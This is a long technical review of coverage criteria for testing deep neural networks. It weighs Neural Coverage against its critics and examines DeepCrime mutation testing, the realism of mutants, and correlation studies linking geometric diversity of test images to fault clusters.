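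Statisticians often treat this sensitivity to outliers as a problem. Ellison (2018), in *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data*, warns that outliers can make the usual covariance badly overestimate that of the underlying population. One remedy Ellison describes is to calculate the covariance from only the subset of the data, often half or three quarters of it, that has the least spread. Testers have good reason to care about outliers, but a score that depends so heavily on them is a poor guide to the rest of the test set.

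The covariances cause a similar problem with combinations, which the clown from *DeepXplore* can illustrate. Suppose a layer has one neuron for "red" and one for "nose", each with an output of either 0 or 4. A red car produces (4, 0) and an ordinary face produces (0, 4). With these two pictures, both variances are 4 and the covariance is −4, so the layer's score is 16/4 = 4. Adding the clown (4, 4) and a blue car (0, 0) covers all four possible combinations. The variances are still 4, but the covariance falls to zero, so the score drops to 8/4 = 2.

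For given variances, the score is highest when the two neurons' outputs are perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively. With only two inputs, the correlation is always perfect if both neurons' outputs differ between them. Adding the clown did not raise NC, and in this example it lowers NLC.

### Keeping only the increases

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall as tests are added, so they update the score only when it rises and go back to the previous covariances when a new input would lower it. This makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. In the example, if +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and stays there when +5 and −5 are added. If +5 and −5 come first, the score reaches 25, then rises to only 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added.

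The rule guarantees only that tests added at the end won't lower the score. The two extreme inputs alone still score 100, while the larger set scores 62.5 if its milder inputs run first. The rule therefore prevents the score from falling during a run, but makes it depend on the order of the tests. The rule also gives no credit for testing the clown. After the red car and the ordinary face, adding the clown would lower the score from 4 to 2.67, so the program would ignore it.

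Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of the test images affects NLC. They shuffled the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 20 times and calculated NLC each time on three networks. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores as a percentage of the highest.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

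These figures compare the highest-scoring order with the lowest-scoring one, so two runs picked at random would usually differ by less. The variation could still mislead a tester looking for a small rise after adding a few images, or comparing two similar test sets. It is too small to explain the several-fold differences that Yuan and colleagues report between many of their test sets. Always using the same order removes the variation, but the score then depends on an arbitrary file order.

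### Monotonicity, order independence and an upper bound

Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion needs three properties that NLC lacks. First, it should be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers the score, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. Second, it should be order independent, so that the same tests always get the same score. Ordinary coverage can also vary between runs if some tests are flaky and behave differently each time, but that variation comes from the tests, not the criterion. Third, it should have a known upper bound, so that developers can express coverage as a percentage and decide when to stop.

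Upper bounds have a long history in ordinary testing. Zhu and colleagues define an adequacy criterion as either a stopping rule or a score from 0 to 1, and a tester can turn the score into a stopping rule by choosing a level to reach. Criteria that count a fixed list of regions automatically have all three properties. Kim and colleagues attribute NLC's lack of these properties to two of the eight requirements, continuous outputs and freedom from hyperparameters. Surprise coverage has all three properties, but someone has to choose its limit and its buckets.

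For a single neuron, calculating the variance without dividing by the number of inputs would restore monotonicity. Outputs of +10 and −10 would then score 200, and adding +5 and −5 would raise the score to 250. But adding exact copies of the first two inputs instead would raise it to 400, so the new score would reward repetition. In a layer of three or more neurons, the score could still fall, because a new input can cancel out the covariances. For example, three inputs with outputs of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give undivided covariance-matrix entries whose absolute values add up to 4. Adding an input with outputs of (1, 1, 1) makes every covariance zero and lowers the total to 3.

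Kim and colleagues also mention measures based on volume. For one neuron, a simple version would be the total length of the number line within one unit of any test output. The outputs +10 and −10 cover a length of 4, adding +5 and −5 brings it to 8, and repeated outputs add nothing. This score is continuous and monotone, does not depend on the order of the tests, and increases as the outputs cover a wider range of values. But the distance of one unit is a hyperparameter that somebody has to choose, and the equivalent volume for a layer with hundreds of neurons would be hard to calculate.

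An upper bound wouldn't help NLC much either. Pixel values are limited, so each neuron in an image classifier has a maximum possible variance, even if nobody knows what it is. A test set would get closest to it by splitting the neuron's outputs between the two extremes, with none in between.

Yuan and colleagues reject the comparison with statement coverage. A statement either runs or doesn't, they argue, whereas neuron outputs are continuous and the neurons in a layer work together. They do not try to establish a maximum for NLC, and they advise developers to raise it as far as they can with their test inputs. They add that a criterion with a maximum can't guide further testing once that maximum is reached. On ResNet, with a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring NC to 100%. They wrote this before the critique appeared, and as of December 2026 they do not seem to have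 published a reply.

NC's maximum is certainly too easy to reach, but "as high as possible" is hard to use as a target. The closest they come to a stopping rule is to say that when the variance levels off or tends to fall, this indicates that the tests have explored nearly all of the behaviour. If the neuron in the earlier example stays between -10 and 10, its variance levels off after two tests at those extremes, before any value in between has been tried. A developer following the rule would then gain nothing by adding ordinary inputs. Kim and colleagues do see a use for NLC in guiding automatic test generation, which doesn't need a percentage.

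### The weight of the last layer

NLC adds up the scores of all layers, but the last layer accounted for over 89% of the total on every network and dataset that Kim and colleagues examined. ResNet50 has 54 layers by Yuan and colleagues' count, so the other 53 together contributed less than 11%.

The formula corrects for the number of neurons in a layer but not for the size of their outputs. Variances and covariances grow with the square of the outputs, so a layer whose outputs are ten times as large scores 100 times as high. In a network of ReLU neurons, multiplying one hidden layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would multiply that hidden layer's score by 100 without changing the network's answer to any input.

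A classifier's last layer holds the class scores, so NLC mostly measures how widely those scores vary. Kim and colleagues consider the possible defence that deeper layers represent more abstract features and that other researchers often choose the deepest layer on purpose. They reply that Yuan and colleagues wanted to combine information from all the layers, but that adding the layers' coverage scores doesn't achieve this.

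They suggest reporting each layer separately, much as coverage tools for ordinary software report each file. But one test set may score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, which leaves no overall ranking. To get a single figure, a tester would first have to put the layers on a common scale.

### The determinant as an alternative

Kim and colleagues also object to adding up the entries of the covariance matrix, because very different matrices can have the same sum. They give this example for a layer with three neurons:

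$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first matrix, the middle neuron varies with each of the others. In the second, the two outer neurons vary together and the middle one is uncorrelated with both. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives both layers the same score, 1.78.

They propose using the determinant instead, a single number that depends on the volume of the cloud of outputs. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They also considered two simpler measures. The sum of the variances is quick to calculate but ignores correlations, and the variance along the direction of greatest spread ignores most of the variation in other directions.

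For two neurons, the determinant is the product of their variances minus the square of their covariance, so it is lower when the neurons move in lockstep. In the clown example, it is 4 × 4 − 4² = 0 for the red car and the ordinary face, and 16 for all four pictures. The determinant ranks the complete set higher, as a tester would want, but NLC ranks it lower.

The determinant doesn't solve the other problems, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. For a single neuron it is the variance, so it falls from 100 to 62.5 just as NLC does. It has no known maximum and takes longer to calculate. It would also make the imbalance between layers worse, because doubling all the outputs of a ten-neuron layer multiplies its NLC score by four but its determinant by about a million.

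In practice, the determinant would often be zero. If one neuron gives the same output for every test input, its variance and all its covariances are zero, so the determinant for the whole layer is zero however much the other neurons vary. This happens, for example, when a ReLU neuron outputs zero throughout the test set.

The number of inputs matters too. Ellison notes that a covariance matrix has a determinant of zero whenever there are at least as many variables as observations, which here means at least as many neurons as test inputs. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 neurons, one per class, so any test set of up to 1,000 images would score zero on that layer. A team that can afford to label only 500 images couldn't use this score to choose them. Adding a small constant to each variance would avoid the zeros, but testers would have to pick the constant, and Yuan and colleagues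 designed NLC to spare them that kind of choice.

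## Comparisons of purpose-built test sets

To evaluate Neural Coverage (NLC), Yuan and colleagues built groups of test sets, decided in advance which set in each group should score higher, and then checked which criteria ranked the sets in that order. Kim and colleagues think several of the expected orders are wrong, though they do not dispute the measurements.

The experiments used ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV2 with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a few other networks. Every score below is the coverage a test set adds to what the training data already reached.

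### Noisy copies of 100 images

The first comparison was meant to test whether criteria respond to diversity. Yuan and colleagues picked 100 test images at random and made copies with white noise, meaning small random changes to the pixels that leave the picture recognisable. For CIFAR-10, one noisy set had 10,000 images, as many as the real test set, and the other had 100,000. They expected the real test set to score highest because it contains 10,000 different photographs, followed by the larger noisy set and then the smaller one. These are some of the scores on ResNet:

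| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC (threshold 0.75) | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| KMNC (100 sections) | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| NBC | 0% | 4.85% | 1.75% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC produced the expected order here, and it also did so on every other network in the comparison, including one that classifies film reviews. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the older criteria mostly reflect the number of inputs rather than their diversity.

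That description fits neuron coverage (NC), on which the two sets of 10,000 scored similarly and the set of 100,000 scored about twice as high. It doesn't fit *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC), on which the 10,000 noisy copies scored three times as high as the 10,000 real photographs, and ten times as many copies made little further difference. The noise more likely explains the KMNC scores. New clean photographs resemble the clean training photographs, whereas noisy ones push neurons to values that training never produced. KMNC correctly counts those values as new, but a tester may not care about them if the product will never receive noisy pictures.

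NLC also depends on the number of inputs. On ImageNet, using ten times as many noisy copies raised it from 11 to 113 on ResNet, from 50 to 414 on VGG16 and from 86 to 757 on MobileNet. Yuan and colleagues had ranked the larger noisy set above the smaller one, so the increase counted in NLC's favour, even though each set contained copies of only 100 images.

Their experiment with BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class, is better evidence for NLC. Starting from 32,000 inputs, they made one set by keeping a tenth of the inputs for every class, which left 3,200, and another by keeping all the inputs for half of the classes, which left 16,000. They expected the smaller set to score higher because it included every class. On the CIFAR-10 version, the smaller set had an NLC of 654, against 281 for the larger set. With NC at a threshold of 0.75, the smaller set scored lower,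 at 79.7% against 82.9%. NLC was therefore higher for the set with more classes than for the set with more inputs, as one would expect from a measure that rises when outputs form separate clusters. The experiment does not show whether NLC predicts faults, however, because they did not count any of the generated images as wrong.

### Can 100 images be as diverse as 10,000?

Kim and colleagues object that ranking test sets by diversity requires choosing how to measure it. One could compare pixels, the objects in the pictures, or neuron outputs. Two photographs that look almost identical can produce very different neuron outputs, as happens with adversarial examples, so a set that looks repetitive to a person may be diverse when measured by neuron outputs.

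They tried two measures on CIFAR-10. For the first, they made a histogram of the neuron outputs for each image, averaged the histograms over a whole test set, and compared the averages of different sets. Their measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. They repeated the comparison on 20 retrained networks and reported these distances from the full test set:

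| How they chose the 100 images | Distance from the full test set |
|---|---|
| One from each of 100 clusters of similar images, then copied with noise | 0.0000795 |
| At random | 0.0000587 |
| All from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

They conclude that whether noisy sets are less diverse than the original depends on how one picks the 100 images. Yuan and colleagues picked theirs at random, a method that did well here.

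But this distance measures how closely a set's average activations match those of the full test set, and a set can match the average without being diverse. Suppose half the images in a test set make every neuron's output high and the other half make every output low. The averaged histogram is half high and half low. A single image that makes half the outputs high and half low has the same histogram, so 10,000 copies of it would be at zero distance from the full set. The full set is also at zero distance from itself, so no other set could score as more diverse. The experiment shows that 100 random images represent the average of 10,000 well, but the same is true of most random samples.

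The second measure groups images by a simplified description of their content and counts how many groups a test set reaches. The CIFAR-10 test images formed 40 groups, so 40 images, one from each group, were enough for the maximum score. The same weakness makes full neuron coverage so easy to reach. The networks that Yuan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified over 92% of the test images correctly, so 40 typical images would contain about three failures, compared with several hundred in the full set.

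Kim and colleagues are right that anyone who ranks test sets by diversity should say how they measure it. But their two measures are too lenient to overturn this ranking, and by most everyday standards 10,000 different photographs are more varied than 100 photographs with noise added. The KMNC scores are a better counterexample than either measure, because they show that a less varied set reached more new neuron outputs than a more varied set of the same size.

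### Adversarial test sets

To compare fault-revealing power, Yuan and colleagues made adversarial examples with two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) calculates how each pixel affects the network's error and changes the pixels slightly to increase that error. It repeats this many times, moving the image back whenever it gets too far from the original. The Carlini/Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so its changes are usually harder to detect.

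Both attacks succeeded on more than 98% of the images. Since the networks got fewer than 8% of ordinary test images wrong, Yuan and colleagues expected both adversarial sets to score higher than the ordinary test set. They started from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but also reported a PGD version made from the 10,000 test images. The scores on ResNet were:

| Criterion | Test images | CW, from training images | PGD, from training images | PGD, from test images |
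|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC (threshold 0.75) | 2.15% | 0.90% | 1.43% | 0.41% |
| KMNC (100 sections) | 8.52% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NBC | 0% | 3.94% | 13.83% | 9.17% |
| NLC | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 | 8.6 |

Yuan and colleagues regard the first row as a failure because NC ranks the ordinary test set above the CW set, although the CW set contains about 49,000 wrong answers and the test set fewer than 800. They concluded that NC cannot assess fault-revealing power. Of the 11 criteria they compared, only four gave both adversarial sets higher scores than the test set on all three networks: neuron boundary coverage (NBC), strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), one version of surprise coverage, and NLC.

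Kim and colleagues would expect results like those in the first row. The adversarial sets consist of edge cases, and 10,000 new photographs may well exercise more of the network's ordinary behaviour, so NC could be working correctly. NBC's opposite order need not be a mistake either, since attacks tend to push outputs beyond the training range. The two sides disagree about what the numbers should be, so both can accept every number in the table.

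The table can still help to rule out other explanations, the most obvious being size. The adversarial sets made from training images were about five times as large as the test set, so a criterion that only counted inputs would have passed this comparison. Yuan and colleagues used training images because the network had already been trained on their content, so any new coverage should come from the alterations.

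The PGD version made from test images controls for the number of images and their subject, because it uses the same photographs as the ordinary test set and no more of them. Its NLC was still more than eight times as high, and its NC was still lower. The results agree on VGG16, where NLC rose from 404 to 1,584, and on MobileNet, where it rose from 0.6 to 10.4. So neither the number of images nor their subject explains why NLC is higher for PGD images or why NC isn't.

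The evidence from CW is weaker. Yuan and colleagues reported no CW version made from test images, and NLC was only modestly higher for the larger CW set: 2.4 against 1.0 on ResNet, 931 against 404 on VGG16, and 0.9 against 0.6 on MobileNet. The larger set had five times as many images, which might account for the whole difference, since NLC rose steeply with the number of noisy copies.

Yuan and colleagues attribute KMNC's zeros to adversarial examples mainly pushing neurons outside their training range, where KMNC doesn't count them. The zeros are still odd, because small changes to the pixels should leave many outputs in the early layers almost unchanged. If 10,000 test photographs reach 8.52% of the sections for the first time, slightly altered versions should reach at least a few of the same sections.

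One fault can also cause many failures. Nearly 50,000 wrong answers may have a single cause, which is that small, well-aimed changes mislead the network. Yuan and colleagues mention that the wrong answers were spread evenly over all the classes, which suggests some variety but doesn't show that they had different causes. The adversarial sets contain more failures than the test set, but nobody has counted the distinct faults.

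### Altered images that keep their predictions

Yuan and colleagues suspected that some criteria had passed for the wrong reason. NBC might rise because an attack had altered the pixels, whether or not the network gave a wrong answer. They picked 1,000 test images at random and applied PGD or CW alterations that did not change the network's predictions, calling the resulting sets AP, for adversarial-perturbed. They expected AP to score above zero, because it contained 1,000 varied images, but below the full test set, which was ten times as large and caused more failures.

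With CW alterations on ResNet, NBC was 3.33% for AP and zero for the test set. It was only slightly higher, at 3.94%, for the 50,000 CW images, nearly all of which fooled the network. In this case at least, NBC depended very little on whether the network's answers were wrong, so Yuan and colleagues' suspicion looks correct. NBC and SNAC failed on all six combinations of network and attack, and the surprise measure passed on only one.

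NLC passed on all six. On ResNet, its value was 0.20 for the PGD version of AP and 0.13 for the CW version, compared with 1.03 for the test set. But a count of inputs would also have passed, since 1,000 is more than zero and less than 10,000, so the comparison doesn't show that NLC responds to wrong answers any more than NBC does. A better experiment would start with the same 1,000 photographs each time, alter them by similar amounts, and compare a version that changes the predictions with one that doesn't.

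AP may also have contained failures. If the random selection included images the network already got wrong, keeping the predictions would have kept those failures, perhaps as many as 80 in 1,000.

Kim and colleagues raise the different objection that AP may be a good test set. The alterations move images closer to the decision boundary, even if no image crosses it. Retraining the network on new data shifts the boundary, and images near it are among the first to get a different answer. A test set of such images could therefore catch errors introduced by retraining that ordinary photographs would miss. Kim and colleagues tested this idea with mutants.

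### How DeepCrime makes and kills mutants

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) introduced a tool that makes mutants of neural networks by inserting a defect before training. It might delete part of the training data, mislabel some examples, lower the learning rate or remove a layer's activation function. The tool then trains the network as usual, so the defect affects what it learns. It offers 24 types of change, drawn from three studies of real faults. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella are also authors of the 2026 critique.

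Deciding whether a test set has detected a mutant is harder for neural networks than for ordinary software because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights. Two networks trained by the same program will disagree on some inputs even if neither has a defect. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and measures the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set. It counts the mutant as killed if the difference between the two groups' accuracies is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, is at least 0.5.

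With 20 networks in each group, an ordinary significance test would require a *d* of about 0.64, which would make it the stricter condition. If accuracy typically varied by 0.2 percentage points between training runs, an average difference of about 0.13 points, or 13 images in a test set of 10,000, would kill the mutant.

Killing mutants and producing failures are different kinds of fault-revealing power. Humbatova and colleagues say that an input contributes to a kill if the original network gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong. An image that the original network misclassifies therefore can't contribute. A set of successful adversarial examples could produce thousands of failures on a network and still be bad at detecting its mutants, unless retrained copies of the original got many of the images right.

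### 44 mutants against 46

Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants for CIFAR-10. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them, and their own AP set killed 46. They say this directly contradicts Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the test set reveals more faults than AP.

The two AP sets may not be comparable. Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 images, and they ranked AP lower partly because the original test set was ten times as large. Kim and colleagues write that they altered "the original test set", which suggests all 10,000 images, but they do not give the size of the altered set. If their AP set was as large as the original, they tested a different ranking from the one they meant to refute. If it had only 1,000 images, its result would be more impressive, because accuracy measured on fewer images is less precise, which makes small differences harder to detect.

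A gap of two mutants is also small compared with the uncertainty in each verdict. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated DeepCrime's procedure on a network that reads handwritten digits. They trained 200 copies of the original network and 200 copies of each of five mutants, each mutant with a different share of the training data removed. They then repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 copies of a mutant at random and applied DeepCrime's test, using the same test set each time. They also compared originals with other originals.

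| Training data removed | Share of trials in which the test declared a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

For the mutants in the middle of the table, DeepCrime was about as likely to declare a kill as not. At a rate of 6%, it would also declare about six kills among 101 "mutants" that had no defect. If Kim and colleagues had tried the two test sets on separately trained networks, and just eight of their mutants were borderline, a gap of two kills between the sets would be typical. They probably used the same trained networks for both sets, which would remove some but not all of this variation.

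The result is best read as a tie. That is still a problem for Yuan and colleagues, who needed the test set to be clearly better. The result does not show that moving images towards the boundary makes them better at revealing faults.

Kim and colleagues also don't report how many mutants the two sets killed in common, so together the sets might have killed from 46 to 90 different mutants. If the total were close to 90, each set would be finding defects that the other missed, which would matter much more than the difference of two between their kill counts.

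An earlier experiment more strongly supports the idea that images near the boundary are useful. Humbatova and colleagues kept only the 4,813 of MNIST's 10,000 test images that the network classified with complete confidence. Averaged over the types of defect, the share of mutants killed fell from 100% to 12%, counting only mutants that the training data could kill. For a network that recognises speakers, removing the half of the recordings that it recognised with less confidence lowered the share from 85% to 47%. They didn't compare these results with those for random subsets of the same size, but halving the test set is unlikely to account for such a large drop on MNIST.

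AP beat the ordinary test set by only two mutants, a smaller margin than one might expect if uncertain images matter that much. One possible reason is that an attack moves an image towards the boundary of one particular trained network, while DeepCrime retrains the network 20 times and the boundary shifts slightly each time. An image altered to sit close to one boundary may be far from the others. Naturally ambiguous images, such as a 4 that looks like a 9, are more likely to be close to all of them.

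### Are mutants good stand-ins for real faults?

All of this assumes that a test set that kills mutants would also expose real faults. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, doubt that this assumption carries over from ordinary software to machine learning. They compare training to test-driven development, in which developers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. On this view the training examples are tests, so mislabelling some of them changes the tests, not the program. Altering a finished network does change the program, but often in ways that never happen in practice, such as suddenly duplicating a layer.

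They also question the assumption that mutants are small mistakes in nearly correct programs. Retraining a network without any changes can alter it considerably, so it is unclear what counts as a small mistake. Some of the most serious faults, such as biased data collection, don't come from a small mistake that a tool could plant.

The objection about training data is partly a matter of definitions. Whatever the procedure is called, a tester can mislabel some training data to find out whether a test set would expose the errors. The objection about realism is more serious. DeepCrime partly answers it by imitating mistakes that developers have reported, but it makes only one change at a time. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), by the same five researchers as the critique, notes that real faults can combine several mistakes, such as a wrong activation function and a wrong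 loss function. The researchers suggest that applying DeepCrime repeatedly could produce such combinations.

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults from four public collections. For each fault they trained the faulty version, the corrected version and a range of mutants of the corrected version, five times each. They then estimated, for every test input $x$, the probability $p_F(x)$ that the corrected network gets it right and the faulty one gets it wrong, and the corresponding probability $p_M(x)$ for each mutant. From these they calculated two scores:

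$$\text{coupling}=\frac{\sum_x \min(p_M(x),\,p_F(x))}{\sum_x p_M(x)},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_x \min(p_M(x),\,p_F(x))}{\sum_x \max(p_M(x),\,p_F(x))}.$$

Coupling is roughly the share of mutant-revealing inputs that also reveal the real fault. Overlap is the number of inputs that reveal both the mutant and the fault, divided by the number that reveal at least one of them. If a mutant causes errors on 100 images and the real fault on 230, with 55 in common, coupling is 55/100, or 0.55, and overlap is 55/275, or 0.2.

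DeepCrime's typical results were close to those figures. Most of its types of change had a median coupling above 0.5, with the best at about 0.6, but median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. DeepCrime did better than DeepMutation++, a tool that alters networks after training. DeepCrime's mutants had the higher median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the higher median overlap for 64, although Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for DeepCrime. Both scores were lower for faults in the training data than for faults in the training program.

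An input that exposes one of DeepCrime's mutants therefore has a fair chance of exposing the real fault too, but usually many inputs that expose the real fault do not expose the mutant. Ahmed and colleagues compared individual inputs, not whole test sets, so they did not measure whether test sets that kill more mutants also catch more real faults. Several studies of ordinary software have found that they tend to.

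The practical argument for mutants is that real faults are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study that could reproduce fewer than 4% of the deep learning faults reported on two popular developer websites. Kim and colleagues would also prefer a large collection of real faults and recommend mutants only until one exists. For now, mutants can reveal large differences between test sets, such as the drop from 100% to 12% on MNIST, but they are too rough a substitute to show which set would catch more real faults when the scores are as close as 46 to 44.

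## Correlation studies on natural inputs

In a correlation study, researchers draw many test sets at random from the same ordinary data and check whether the sets with higher coverage also expose more faults. This avoids much of the variation among purpose-built test sets, which tend to differ in several ways at once, such as size, subject and how an attack changed the images. The inputs are natural, meaning that nobody altered them to mislead the network, although some may still be ambiguous or unusual.

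### Random subsets of equal size

Suppose a tester has 10,000 labelled test images and draws 60 random subsets of 1,000. The tester calculates the coverage of each subset, counts the failures or faults it exposes, and ranks the subsets on both measures. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The subsets are all the same size because larger ones would usually score higher on both measures. With 60 subsets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

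Random subsets of the same data are very similar. If a network gets 12% of the images wrong, 1,000 random images will contain about 120 failures, and 19 subsets in 20 will contain between 100 and 140. This design is therefore demanding for a coverage criterion, because one that could easily separate a good test set from a terrible one might still fail to rank 60 sets that differ only by chance.

### Grouping failures into faults

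The most detailed study of this kind is *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021). It used six pairs of networks and datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Failures in the test data | Clusters of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
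| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 1,215 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 82.93% | 1,707 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 147 |

They wanted to count distinct faults, so they grouped similar failures in four steps:

1. They ran each network on its training and test images and collected all the images it got wrong.
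2. They fed those images to VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, which described each image with 512 numbers, called features. To these they added the correct class and the wrong answer.
3. A program called UMAP compressed the 514 numbers into fewer, keeping similar images close together.
4. Another program, HDBSCAN, looked for dense groups of images and set aside any that belonged to none.

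Each group, or cluster, counts as one fault, and a test set reveals the fault if it contains at least one failure from that cluster. The number of clusters depends on the settings of the two programs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations for each pair and chose the one that gave the tightest and best-separated clusters, then inspected the results by eye.

They also checked whether the failures in a cluster share a cause. If so, retraining the network on some of them should fix the others. For each of the ten largest clusters on each of the two CIFAR-10 networks, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%, all of which it had previously got wrong. On average, retraining corrected 67% of these held-out images for the 12-layer network and 69% for ResNet20, compared with 28% and 30% of the images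 in other clusters.

The gap between those figures is better evidence than the 67% or 69% alone, since retraining fixed more than a quarter of the images even in clusters it didn't target. The gap suggests that the largest clusters group related failures, but it doesn't prove that each cluster has a single cause. If a cluster consists mostly of cats that the network mistook for dogs, retraining on those images might just make the network more likely to answer "cat".

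HDBSCAN left between 3% and 9% of the test failures outside any cluster, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues discarded these failures. They acknowledge that this undercounts the faults but think it matters more to detect the faults that cause frequent failures. An isolated failure could still be the only sign of a rare fault, and finding rare faults is one reason to want a broad test set.

### Geometric diversity

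Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with measures of how varied the images are. The most successful was geometric diversity. If $V_S$ is a table with one row for each image in the set $S$ and one column for each VGG-16 feature, then

$$G(S)=\det\left(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

$G(S)$ is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the rows, drawn as arrows from the origin. This volume is large when the arrows point in very different directions.

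If two images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), their feature vectors are at right angles and the score is 1. If the second image has the features (0.8, 0.6) instead, it is more like the first, and the score drops to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two identical images score zero.

Geometric diversity resembles the determinant that Kim and colleagues proposed for Neural Coverage (NLC), but uses inputs instead of neurons. That determinant is no use for small test sets, whereas geometric diversity is zero when there are more images than features. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest using a VGG-16 layer with more features.

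The measure needs neither labels nor the tested network. A set of images therefore has the same score for every network, even though two networks may fail on different images. The measure also isn't monotone, because adding a copy of an image already in the set reduces the score to zero. It can help a tester choose between sets of equal size, but not decide when a set is complete.

To check that geometric diversity measures variety, Aghababaeyan and colleagues started with sets of 100 images from one class and gradually replaced images until each set contained all ten classes. Geometric diversity rose with every class added. A simpler measure, based on the standard deviation of each feature, also tended to rise but sometimes dipped. They note that a set with two tight, widely separated groups of near-identical images can score higher on this simpler measure than a set in which every image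 is different. NLC has much the same weakness.

### What correlated with faults

For each of the six pairs, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000). This gave 30 correlations per measure, one for each pair and size. They tested seven coverage criteria, so there were 210 correlations between coverage and faults. The table shows how many of these were positive and statistically significant.

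| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC) | 5 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage (NC) | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

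Of the 210 correlations for coverage, 18 were positive and significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be a slight link, but no criterion showed it consistently. Coverage was also a poor guide to variety, since only 13 of the 175 correlations between a coverage criterion and geometric diversity were positive and significant.

Geometric diversity did much better, though its correlations were modest. They ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 on the first four pairs in the earlier table and averaged 0.31. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking, so a tester who picked the more diverse of two random sets would still often pick the one that reveals fewer faults.

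Those correlations also varied surprisingly little. If the true value were 0.31 throughout and the sets were independent, correlations based on 60 sets would typically differ from it by about 0.12, and only about two thirds would be significant. The reported correlations typically differed from 0.31 by only 0.04, and all 30 were significant. The coverage correlations on the same four pairs varied much more, from −0.30 to 0.36, as one would expect with so few sets. A replication by another team would be worthwhile.

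Another possible problem is that geometric diversity and the clusters both use the same VGG-16 features, which might by itself create a correlation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this on two of the pairs by clustering all the test images, including those the network got right. Sets that reached more of these general clusters did not reveal more faults. This reduces the concern but does not remove it, because counting clusters is a cruder measure of variety than geometric diversity.

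### The result depends on counting faults

Before they counted clusters, Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried the misprediction rate, the share of images that a network gets wrong. In those preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with it. Geometric diversity showed an advantage only after they grouped failures into faults. This evidence gives a tester who just wants as many wrong answers as possible no reason to prefer a diverse set.

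They attribute this to many failures repeating the same fault, which makes sense for large sets. On the 12-layer network, 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images would produce about 170 failures. If the 187 clusters were equally large, those failures would fall into about 110 of them, so about 60 would be repeats.

The difference is harder to explain for small sets. A random set of 100 images would produce about 17 failures in about 16 clusters. With so few repeats, ranking the sets by faults should give almost the same order as ranking them by failures. Yet geometric diversity correlated significantly with faults at this size too. Clusters of very unequal size might explain part of the difference, and so might the preliminary figures, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues left out of the paper.

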